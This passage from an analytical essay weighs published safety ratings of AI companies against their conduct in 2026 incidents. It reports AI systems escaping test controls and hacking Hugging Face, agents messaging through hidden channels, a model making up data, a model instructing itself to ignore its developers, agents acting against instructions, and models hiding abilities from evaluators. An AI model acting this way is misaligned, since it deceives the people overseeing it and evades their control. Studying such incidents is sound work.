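| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (3rd) | 2.01 (3rd) | C | Both times |
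| Meta | 1.10 (6th) | 1.32 (4th) | D+ | 2026 only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (5th) | 0.88 (5th) | D- | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (8th) | 0.87 (6th) | D- | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 (4th) | 0.65 (7th) | F | 2025 only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (7th) | 0.47 (8th) | F | Neither time |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 (9th) | F | No |

The top three are well ahead of the rest in both editions, and that gap is probably real. The order lower down means less. In December, only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth. Alibaba Cloud has since risen two places although its score fell. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, just enough to cross the line between the two grades. (One passage in the report still gives it a C+.)

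Meta's rise from sixth to fourth and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh are larger changes, but they may partly reflect how much each company disclosed. Meta answered the survey this time and xAI did not, the reverse of December. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers also provide evidence for others. xAI's grades fell most in governance (from D to F) and information sharing (from C to D), the two domains where not answering is likely to lower a company's grade most. Reviewers also had substantive complaints, including that they saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Since December, two reviewers have left the panel and one has joined, and the institute has added indicators on safety incidents and military use.

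The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so nobody outside it can work out a margin of error. By a rough calculation, if three reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade from C to B-, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.04 (0.7 ÷ 3 ÷ 6). That is more than OpenAI's score fell between editions and four times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

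The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. It cannot rate some important practices, such as how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this information.

### How much of the index concerns emergencies

Only two of the 37 indicators directly concern what a company does after something goes wrong. One, new in this edition, covers major safety incidents and how the company responded to them, and the other covers reporting serious incidents to governments. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, these two would account for about 3.5 per cent of the overall score (1/54 + 1/60). By comparison, rapid response made up 19.2 per cent of the 2019 GHS Index.

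Some other indicators are indirectly relevant. Risk governance covers who has the authority to make safety decisions, and another indicator covers how companies monitor models they use internally. But a company could do well on both and still react slowly in an emergency.

The survey does include one question about emergency response. It asks whether the company:

- can return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours, and has tested this in the past year;
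- can quickly restrict what a model does, such as browsing the web, and has tested this in the past year;
- has held a full live emergency drill in the past year;
- has a written emergency plan with a named commander and a 24-hour duty rota;
- has 24-hour contacts with government agencies for particular dangers, such as biological weapons.

Only Z.ai, a Chinese company with an overall grade of D-, ticked all five. OpenAI instead described its own arrangements, saying that it could withdraw or restrict models quickly and had staff on call, but did not mention a drill. Anthropic referred the institute to its published policies.

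Z.ai has no published safety framework and got an F for governance. It may be better prepared for an emergency than its grade suggests, or it may just have been more willing to tick boxes. An outside observer at one drill could provide better evidence than any of these answers.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in managing the risks of AI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on practices in other dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its decisions. Each criterion gets one of seven scores between 0 and 100 per cent. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results. The team published quotations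 and reasons for all 780 scores, so anyone can see exactly where they disagree.

One criterion measures whether a company states, at least in words, the most risk it will accept from each danger. Meta scored 75 per cent because it described the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams. xAI got 50 per cent for giving a figure for misuse but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10 per cent because it referred to severe harm without defining it. Because these scores depend on clarity, a company that clearly announced it would accept an enormous risk could also do well.

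Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for the Canadian company Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. OpenAI scored 33 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 per cent, the score a company would get if it matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion. The researchers call their criteria aspirational, so the low scores don't mean that the frameworks are worthless. But the ceiling shows that most companies could improve a lot by copying commitments that competitors have already made.

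The ceiling is highest for governance, at 75 per cent, but the median company scores only 20 per cent. Governance covers the decision-making authority that would matter in an emergency. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk is zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

The most relevant criterion for emergencies is whether a company commits to stopping development if its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all scored 50 per cent on it, although the Future of Life Institute ranks Anthropic first and gives xAI an F. The other eight companies mostly scored 25 per cent or less. The scoring scale may be too coarse, since xAI's commitment, which uses the word "may", received the same score as OpenAI's firmer promise. Another possible explanation is that none of the four had made a promise that outsiders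 could rely on.

Stelling and colleagues say they scored documents rather than practice. A company with good procedures but a thin document would therefore score too low, and one that broke its detailed promises would score too high. They also checked whether a framework described a process, not how good the process was, so a company could get credit for hiring an outside auditor who lacked the skill or independence to find problems.

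Some of the scores are already out of date. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, but Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, after the assessment closed. Google DeepMind and Meta published new versions that April. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, but the percentages here are for the older documents. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. The researchers disclosed this, and it doesn't necessarily mean they were lenient, but a company that gets help from the people who design the assessment has an advantage.

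### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and sharing information. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Unlike the Future of Life Institute, the researchers did not use news reports or leaks.

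The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple, which had signed about a year after most of the others, came last with 13.3 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. (The 17 per cent comes from the paper's abstract. The body gives 22.9 per cent, which doesn't fit the individual results described.) A zero may mean only that a company kept its security arrangements secret, which can be sensible. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that let a government institute test their models.

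Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed 75.6 per cent of the time before they discussed their differences. They would have agreed about half the time even if they had both given out points at random, at the average rate. The researchers blame the vague wording of the commitments for much of the disagreement.

Some points were easy to earn. The highest average score, 92.2 per cent, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did other things that undermined it. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

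### AI Lab Watch and the rating of models

AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, rates what companies do to avert catastrophic risks from AI. Its ratings draw on a wider range of evidence than SaferAI's, including safety research. The site was last updated in September 2025. Stelling and colleagues report that it gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

A newer index rates models instead of companies. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces a Safety Index that combines five sets of tests. These measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, including ones that use common tricks to get around its safeguards, and how often it answers similar but harmless ones. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the top score. The overall score gives more weight to refusing the harmful requests.

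The tests measure what models do, so a company's score is harder to raise with a well-written policy. But they currently cover only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and industry partners including Microsoft and NVIDIA helped choose those harms. They also don't measure whether a company would notice if its safeguards failed, or whether it would then withdraw the model.

The Future of Life Institute rates companies, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

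### How closely the ratings agree

The table shows every company that appears in at least two of the three main ratings. Google DeepMind's score in the last column is for Google as a whole.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 76.7% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 66.7% |
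| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | – |
| Microsoft | – | 18% | 73.3% |
| Amazon | – | 18% | 66.7% |
| NVIDIA | – | 16% | 50.0% |
| Cohere | – | 8% | 43.3% |

A rank correlation compares the order in which two ratings place the companies, not the scores themselves. With n companies, where d is the difference between a company's two ranks:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's study rank the five companies they share in the same order, except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. Those two companies' ranks each differ by one place and the other three match, so the Spearman rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.9.

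That is close agreement, but five companies is a very small sample. Of the 120 possible orders, five would match SaferAI's at least this well, so unrelated rankings would agree this closely about 4 per cent of the time. Counting equally strong disagreement as well, as researchers usually do, gives a p-value of about 0.08. The result is also sensitive to small changes. With the December 2025 edition of the index, in which xAI was narrowly ahead of Meta, the correlation is only 0.7.

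SaferAI's study and the White House study both rate eight of the same companies, and the rank correlation between their ratings is 0.86. A correlation this high would rarely arise by chance among eight companies, so the two sets of ratings measure something in common.

The raters disagree most about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI puts Meta one percentage point ahead. The other ratings that cover both companies put Google DeepMind ahead, and AI Lab Watch does so by a wide margin. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework made more explicit commitments on how it would model risks and monitor released models, while Google DeepMind often left itself discretion. Ratings that include safety research and other documents favour Google DeepMind. They are more useful for comparing companies' wider safety work, while SaferAI's ranking is more useful for comparing what companies have promised.

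### Why agreement is not prediction

The ratings use different methods but are not fully independent. For its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, though the institute's own reviewers chose the grades. It also used AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research. Some agreement between the ratings is therefore due to this shared material, as it was between the GHS Index and the JEE.

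Even raters who never shared evidence would mostly read the same company documents. If a company wrongly claimed that it could withdraw a model within hours, every rater who believed the claim would make the same mistake, and their scores would still agree.

The shared factor could also be how much a company publishes. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4 per cent and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent. The forum publishes reports intended partly to help companies meet such commitments. Its members may be more careful, but they are also mostly large companies that can afford staff to write and publish safety policies. The GHS Index had a similar problem, as countries with good government websites tended to score well.

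Two ratings that agree closely will tend to be either both good or both poor predictors of how well companies handle emergencies, but their agreement can't show which. For example, if two ratings have a correlation of 0.9 and one has no correlation with emergency performance, the other's correlation with emergency performance can be at most 0.44, the square root of 1 − 0.9². The GHS Index and the JEE also agreed closely, and neither predicted COVID-19 deaths well.

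## What AI companies did when tested, set against their ratings

Most of the well-documented cases of AI companies responding to danger date from 2026. The two companies with the best ratings, Anthropic and OpenAI, both slowed some work when AI models behaved dangerously. But Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI had left some incidents unpublished for months. Nearly all the evidence concerns these two companies, so it can't show whether highly rated companies act better than poorly rated ones.

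### How to compare a rating with conduct

A fair comparison uses the last rating published before each event. The AI Safety Index suits this best because the Future of Life Institute publishes it about twice a year. One edition came out on 2 December 2025, according to the institute's press release (Cumming, 2025), and the next in July 2026. Events between those dates should be compared with the December grades, even if the July edition discusses them. For example, the July report mentions the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June, but the reviewers received their evidence on 3 June, before the withdrawal.

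The comparison must also establish what the company had said it would do, what it did and when, and who confirms that account. Company statements are often the only detailed source, so confirmation from officials or news organisations matters.

A company's conduct is separate from the harm others cause. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the criminal is responsible for the attack. The company's conduct consists of the safeguards it built and how fast it reacted.

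I count a rating as matching a company's conduct if a highly rated company kept its word or acted promptly, or if a poorly rated one did not. This is a loose standard, and a strict test would need many companies facing the same emergency, as countries faced the same virus.

### Images made with Grok

Around January 2026, people used Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people. In its July index, the Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers gave xAI an F for current harms and criticised it over the "mass generation of CSAM" (child sexual abuse material) and the use of Grok to "nudify people including minors".

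That F came after the event, so it can't count as a forecast. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had a D in the December edition and ranked fourth of eight companies. The low grade fits what happened, but four companies ranked lower, so anyone using the ranking to predict which company would have such a scandal would have suspected them first.

Users asked for the images, so the conduct to judge xAI on is its safeguards and its response. The index's summary of the reviewers' comments describes the harm but not how quickly xAI acted. The case is therefore evidence of weak safeguards more than of how xAI behaves in a crisis.

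### Promises to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, says the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as a more flexible set of responses. The index's reviewers say Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do.

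Anthropic's stated reason is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer quotes this passage of the policy and also quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also says the new version is meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a safety roadmap and for risk reports with outside review.

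The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

Anthropic's argument has some force, since a company that stops alone gives up influence and may not slow the technology much. But every company can make the same argument. If four companies each promise to pause only when the other three do, none of them has to pause first. Stelling and colleagues had warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall everywhere. Conditional promises also make ratings less useful, because one company's score doesn't show what its rivals will do.

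The July index records similar retreats at three other companies:

- OpenAI's updated framework leaves room to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently.
- Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier versions.
- Meta has also weakened its commitments to pause.

By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopping under the same verifiable terms. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That could affect how harshly they judge a retreat, but Anthropic's change is clear from its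 own documents.

The ratings gave little warning of that change. Anthropic ranked first in December, less than three months before it dropped the promise. Its overall score barely moved afterwards, although one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". It also received the highest grade for its framework, a B-. The reviewers may well have been right that Anthropic's document was still the most detailed, but ranking first was not a reliable sign that the company would keep its pause commitment.

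SaferAI's study, by Stelling and colleagues, gave a better general warning. They found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and that some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They argue that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

Anthropic announced and explained its change, which is better than keeping a rule on paper and ignoring it in an emergency. But the effect is similar for someone trying to forecast its conduct, because the company dropped the promise before the summer's emergencies could test it.

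Companies can also change their frameworks faster than anyone rates them. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The latest version the index's reviewers could have seen was 3.3, which Anthropic replaced in the month the index came out.

Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. These fines may encourage companies to keep their promises, but also to promise less.

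At about the same time as it dropped the pause commitment, Anthropic kept a different one. It refused Pentagon terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models, because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The index's reviewers credited Anthropic with its limits but criticised other "questionable military engagements". A single grade can't show that the top-rated company kept one promise under pressure and abandoned another within a few weeks.

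### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m., the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable has the same capabilities as Mythos but more safeguards, so that the public can use it. The order covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company said its only option was to disable both models for everyone. Kahn reported that it did so at 12:25 a.m., about seven hours later. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

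The government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as a narrow technique that involves asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. Before the launch, its own staff, government bodies and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly. Anthropic had said at the launch that narrower methods would sometimes succeed.

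Anthropic restored Fable by 1 July, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the government had relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then it had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised to let federal authorities test future models before release.

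Bove cites a report in *Politico* that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Whether that was poor conduct depends on how dangerous the technique was, and the government's letter gave no details. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish", but the security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by describing its models as weapons.

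The index's grades had no bearing on these events. Anthropic switched off a model within hours, although it was available to hundreds of millions of people. The ratings had not established that the company could do this, and it had not claimed the ability in the institute's survey. But the government made the decision, so the case is little evidence of how soon Anthropic would withdraw a model on its own judgement.

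### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their controls, reached the internet and broken into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the models gained access to limited private data (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It called the incident the most severe of its kind that its models had caused.

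Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, says the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face made the attack public. The group also says OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages through an internal system since 12 May. OpenAI cleared the messages in early July, and the agents found another channel three days later.

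These details come from an opponent and need care, but OpenAI's own statements support the general picture. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI confirmed an internal system was used as a message board. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every test or training run in which models used tools.

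OpenAI ranked second in both editions of the index and led the risk assessment domain in July, so its grades did not suggest this weakness. The reviewers' written comments came closer to identifying what went wrong. They noted that outside testing of OpenAI's models finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, and recommended assessing the risks of internal use first. Stelling and colleagues had likewise found that most companies scored near zero for committing to look for previously unknown risks.

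I would not make too much of this, because the index has many comments on each company and one was likely to fit. Still, the comments are probably more useful than the grade to anyone worried about a particular kind of accident.

### OpenAI's slowdown in August

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

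OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and said it was pausing any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. A White House official confirmed that the company had told the administration it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The July index had recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a threshold, and in this case the company voluntarily gave something close to such a notification.

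On 18 August, OpenAI said it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level, and that the company had determined that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI itself said only that it could not rule this out, and it let some Astra training continue under the new security rules. If OpenAI had promised to stop all development of a Critical model, it did less than it promised. But it acted on a suspicion without waiting for proof, which is what one would want in an emergency.

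It is also unclear how much the framework contributed to the pause. If the two-week pause had ended by the time OpenAI described it on 18 August, it began by 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI had also stopped some work immediately after the Hugging Face break-in. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident alone, but the dates suggest that the break-in started the slowdown and the threshold extended it. The White House official confirmed the delayed release, but the evidence for the halt in training is OpenAI's own account.

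Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public than OpenAI. On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by 2 September Anthropic too had revealed a temporary pause in some advanced training because of concerns about rogue agents.

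Both companies paused some training, although one had dropped its promise to do so and the other had loosened its own. In this case, their high ranks predicted their behavior better than the wording of their frameworks did. The pauses show that a leading company can stop some work without waiting for all its rivals. But they were short and partial, and a company willing to pause for two weeks might still refuse to pause for a year.

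### Disclosures in September

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such cases within weeks.

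OpenAI published the framework on 16 September, along with accounts of six more incidents. Fried and Sabin describe a model that searched public code for leaked access keys and then made up earnings data when it could not find the real figures. Another model wrote itself notes with instructions to ignore its developers, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In a third case, agents working together put a workbook on a public website despite instructions to use only local files.

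The public learned of the earliest incident, from October 2025, about 11 months after it happened. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the cases over the preceding months, so the company may have known about this one for less than 11 months before disclosing it.

OpenAI now aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those involving other organisations, will take longer, and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably be one of them. OpenAI's staff decide which timeline applies to a case, though employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leaders. An analyst quoted by ABC News called the process a step in the right direction but said it "remains internal and voluntary".

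OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the company had signed a European Union code with reporting deadlines. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Those reports go to officials rather than the public, and it is doubtful whether posts on a forgotten wiki would count as either.

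OpenAI had a B- for information sharing in July, level with Google DeepMind and behind only Anthropic. At least some of these incidents had already happened by then, but the public did not know about them. The institute relies largely on what companies disclose, so its reviewers could not have marked OpenAI down for incidents it had not disclosed. OpenAI's later disclosures fit the grade better, but it made them after outsiders had exposed the wiki episode.

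### The cases side by side

The table gives the company's place in the last index before each event. The last column shows whether that rating pointed the right way.

| Event | Last rating | Earlier position | What the company did | Confirmed by | Rating pointed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok images, around January 2026 | xAI 4th, D | Not established | Response not established | Future of Life Institute (harm only) | Partly the right way |
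| Pause policy, February | Anthropic 1st, C+ | Would pause if safeguards were inadequate | Dropped the firm promise | GovAI, Semafor | The wrong way |
| Retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta | Dates vary | Would pause at danger thresholds | Weakened or cancelled this | Future of Life Institute | Unclear |
| Pentagon terms, early 2026 | Anthropic 1st, C+ | Opposed two military uses | Refused the terms | Kahn | The right way |
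| Forced withdrawal, June | Anthropic 1st, C+ | Had said some bypasses would work | Disabled both models within hours | Kahn, Bloomberg | Silent |
| Hugging Face break-in, July | OpenAI 2nd in both editions | Monitored the work it thought riskiest | Missed the escape, then widened monitoring | OpenAI, Fried and Sabin | The wrong way |
| OpenAI slowdown, August | OpenAI 2nd, C | Would halt at the Critical level | Paused some training and Astra work | OpenAI, Axios (release delay) | The right way |
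| Anthropic pause, by September | Anthropic 1st, C+ | Said no pause was needed | Paused some training | Nolan | The right way |
| Incident disclosures, September | OpenAI 2nd, C | Had no public deadline of its own | Published six cases and set deadlines after outsiders exposed another | SiliconANGLE, ABC News | Mixed |

The ratings best predicted whether a company would slow down or refuse a customer when it saw a danger. They were worst at predicting whether a company's promises would last and whether it would notice its own models misbehaving. They did not cover how fast a company could withdraw a model.

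These results can't be combined into a success rate, because the three OpenAI cases from July to September and Anthropic's pause belong largely to one chain of events. Some verdicts are also debatable. Someone who thinks OpenAI should have halted all work on Astra would count the August case against its rating.

The bigger problem is that the table has no comparable case from a lower-rated company. Three of its nine rows count in the ratings' favour, and all three involve companies in the top two places. If xAI or DeepSeek had found a similarly dangerous model and kept training it, that would be real evidence that the ranking predicts behaviour. They might also have paused.

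### Why open companies appear to have more incidents

Counting incidents would be a simpler test, but it would favour secretive companies. The number the public sees depends on three things:

published incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share of those published

Here are two invented companies:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 10 | 30 |
| Share detected | 80% | 20% |
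| Share of those published | 75% | 50% |
| Published incidents | 6 | 3 |

Company A had a third as many incidents as Company B but looks twice as bad because it counted a larger share of its incidents. Countries that counted a larger share of their COVID-19 deaths also looked worse.

Something like this may be happening among real companies. Anthropic said in July that its models had broken into three organisations during testing, ABC News reports. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organisation's system after a testing company made a configuration error, according to an article on US Representative Ted Lieu's website. The three companies that disclosed break-ins, including OpenAI, rank first, second and fourth in the July index. Their models may be better at hacking than those of lower-ranked companies, or the companies may look harder for break-ins and publish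 more. The index's reviewers disagreed about how to treat a similar lack of information when they graded whistleblowing. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there.

Better monitoring will also raise the incident count. OpenAI now requires automated checks on all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. These checks use roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work they monitor. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a warning sign, and they should stop the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If a company's actual incidents fell from 100 to 75 while the share it detected rose from 40 to 80 per cent, it would find 60 incidents instead of 40. Publishing them all would make its safety record look worse, even though it had fewer incidents.

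When outsiders discover an incident, whether the public learns of it depends less on the company's honesty. Researchers found the wiki posts, and Anthropic says the technique for getting around Fable's safeguards came from a report by Amazon. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos had invented online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code. But outsiders mostly study the most capable and widely used models, and all three cases again involve Anthropic or OpenAI. Mistral publishes its models for customers to run and modify themselves, so it may never hear about many of the incidents those models cause.

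The index gives companies mixed incentives to report incidents, because a company that reports one can gain credit for information sharing but lose it for current harms. Reviewers gave Alibaba Cloud credit for properly addressing a case in which its AI agents had acted without permission. A company that expects similar treatment has less reason to hide its next incident.

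## How far the pandemic result carries over to AI companies

Few AI companies have faced a documented emergency, so the pandemic is still the largest test of this kind of score. The reasons the pandemic scorecards forecast poorly mostly apply to ratings of AI companies too. But a company has more control over its models than a country has over a virus, so a good company rating could in principle predict better than the GHS Index did. The AI Safety Index covers only nine companies, too few to test this with an ordinary correlation. Audits and drills could provide better evidence, if outsiders can see how a company acts and publish what they find.

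### What the two kinds of score have in common

Like the GHS Index, ratings of AI companies rest mostly on public documents. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside testers sometimes get access to a company's unpublished material, but mostly to study a model. They knew of no outside assessment of a leading AI company's safety culture, and found that companies' safety claims were often too vague to verify.

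Both kinds of score also give credit for the capacities an organisation has in place, but a company can remove one faster than a country can close its laboratories. Calcalist, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of its models, soon after it disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Other staff may have taken over the work, but a rater who had given OpenAI credit for the team would have had to check whether they had.

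Readers can't learn much from either kind of score about who decides under pressure. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks don't make clear who has the final say or a veto. Suppose a company learns the day before a launch that its model could help someone make a weapon, and its framework says the company "may consider" a pause. Different chief executives could cancel the launch or go ahead with it, and either choice would follow the policy. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are currently more useful for companies' internal work than for making companies accountable.

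These similarities are a good reason to doubt that a highly rated company would respond well in a crisis. They don't prove that company ratings fail to predict performance, because the pandemic result was partly due to factors that don't apply to companies, such as elderly populations and sea borders.

### Where companies differ from countries

Governments usually do not create the viruses they prepare for, but AI companies build the models they have to control and decide what those models can reach and when to release them. Careful testing can therefore prevent an emergency as well as limit one. Safety ratings cover such testing, so they should be better predictors than the pandemic scores. But the companies with the most capable models tend to rank highest, and they may also face the greatest dangers. A fair comparison would have to adjust for how dangerous each company's models are, as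 the pandemic studies adjusted for age, but there is no agreed way to measure that danger.

A company also depends less on public cooperation than a government does. In the pandemic, millions of people had to change their behaviour for a government's plan to work. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off whether or not its users agree, as Anthropic did in June. Because there are fewer steps between the plan and the result, a rating of the plan should predict the result better. This no longer applies once people have downloaded a model, because the company can't stop them from running it.

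Company ratings are also less reliable than country rankings because a company can rewrite its commitments within weeks, as Anthropic has, whereas a country's treaty obligations and trained staff change slowly. Raters could partly correct for this by scoring how hard a commitment is to change, for example whether the board must approve the change and publish its reasons.

Competition also weakens the link between a rating and later conduct. Countries fighting the same virus usually benefited when their neighbours controlled it, but an AI company that pauses may lose customers and staff to a rival that doesn't. A company might therefore pause when it is a year ahead of its rivals but not when it is a month behind, even if its rating is the same. Axios noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether, although the leading companies had signed a joint letter on pacing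 their work.

When a government handles an epidemic badly, its own citizens die and voters can remove it, but most of the people an AI accident harms may never have used the company's product. Executives at AI companies expect the first catastrophe will most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water, according to Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. A company suffers less of the harm from its own slow response than a government does, so a high rating is a weaker sign that it will act fast. Strict liability would shift more of the burden to the company by making it pay for harm even if it was not negligent. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, reports growing interest in the idea.

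When harm spreads this widely, researchers can't compare AI companies by deaths per 100,000 people, as they can Sweden and Thailand, because OpenAI and Meta have no populations of their own. A test of company ratings would have to use the companies' conduct instead. One advantage is that people want the ratings to indicate conduct, and fewer outside factors affect it than affect death rates.

Unlike viruses, AI models may also behave differently when tested. Stelling and colleagues mention that an advanced model could hide dangerous abilities during an evaluation, in which case both the company and its raters would miss them. They also point out that industries such as aviation improved gradually by studying accidents, which won't work for AI harms that are worldwide or irreversible. Raters of AI companies have to hope for far fewer failures to learn from than the hundreds that bank examiners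 had.

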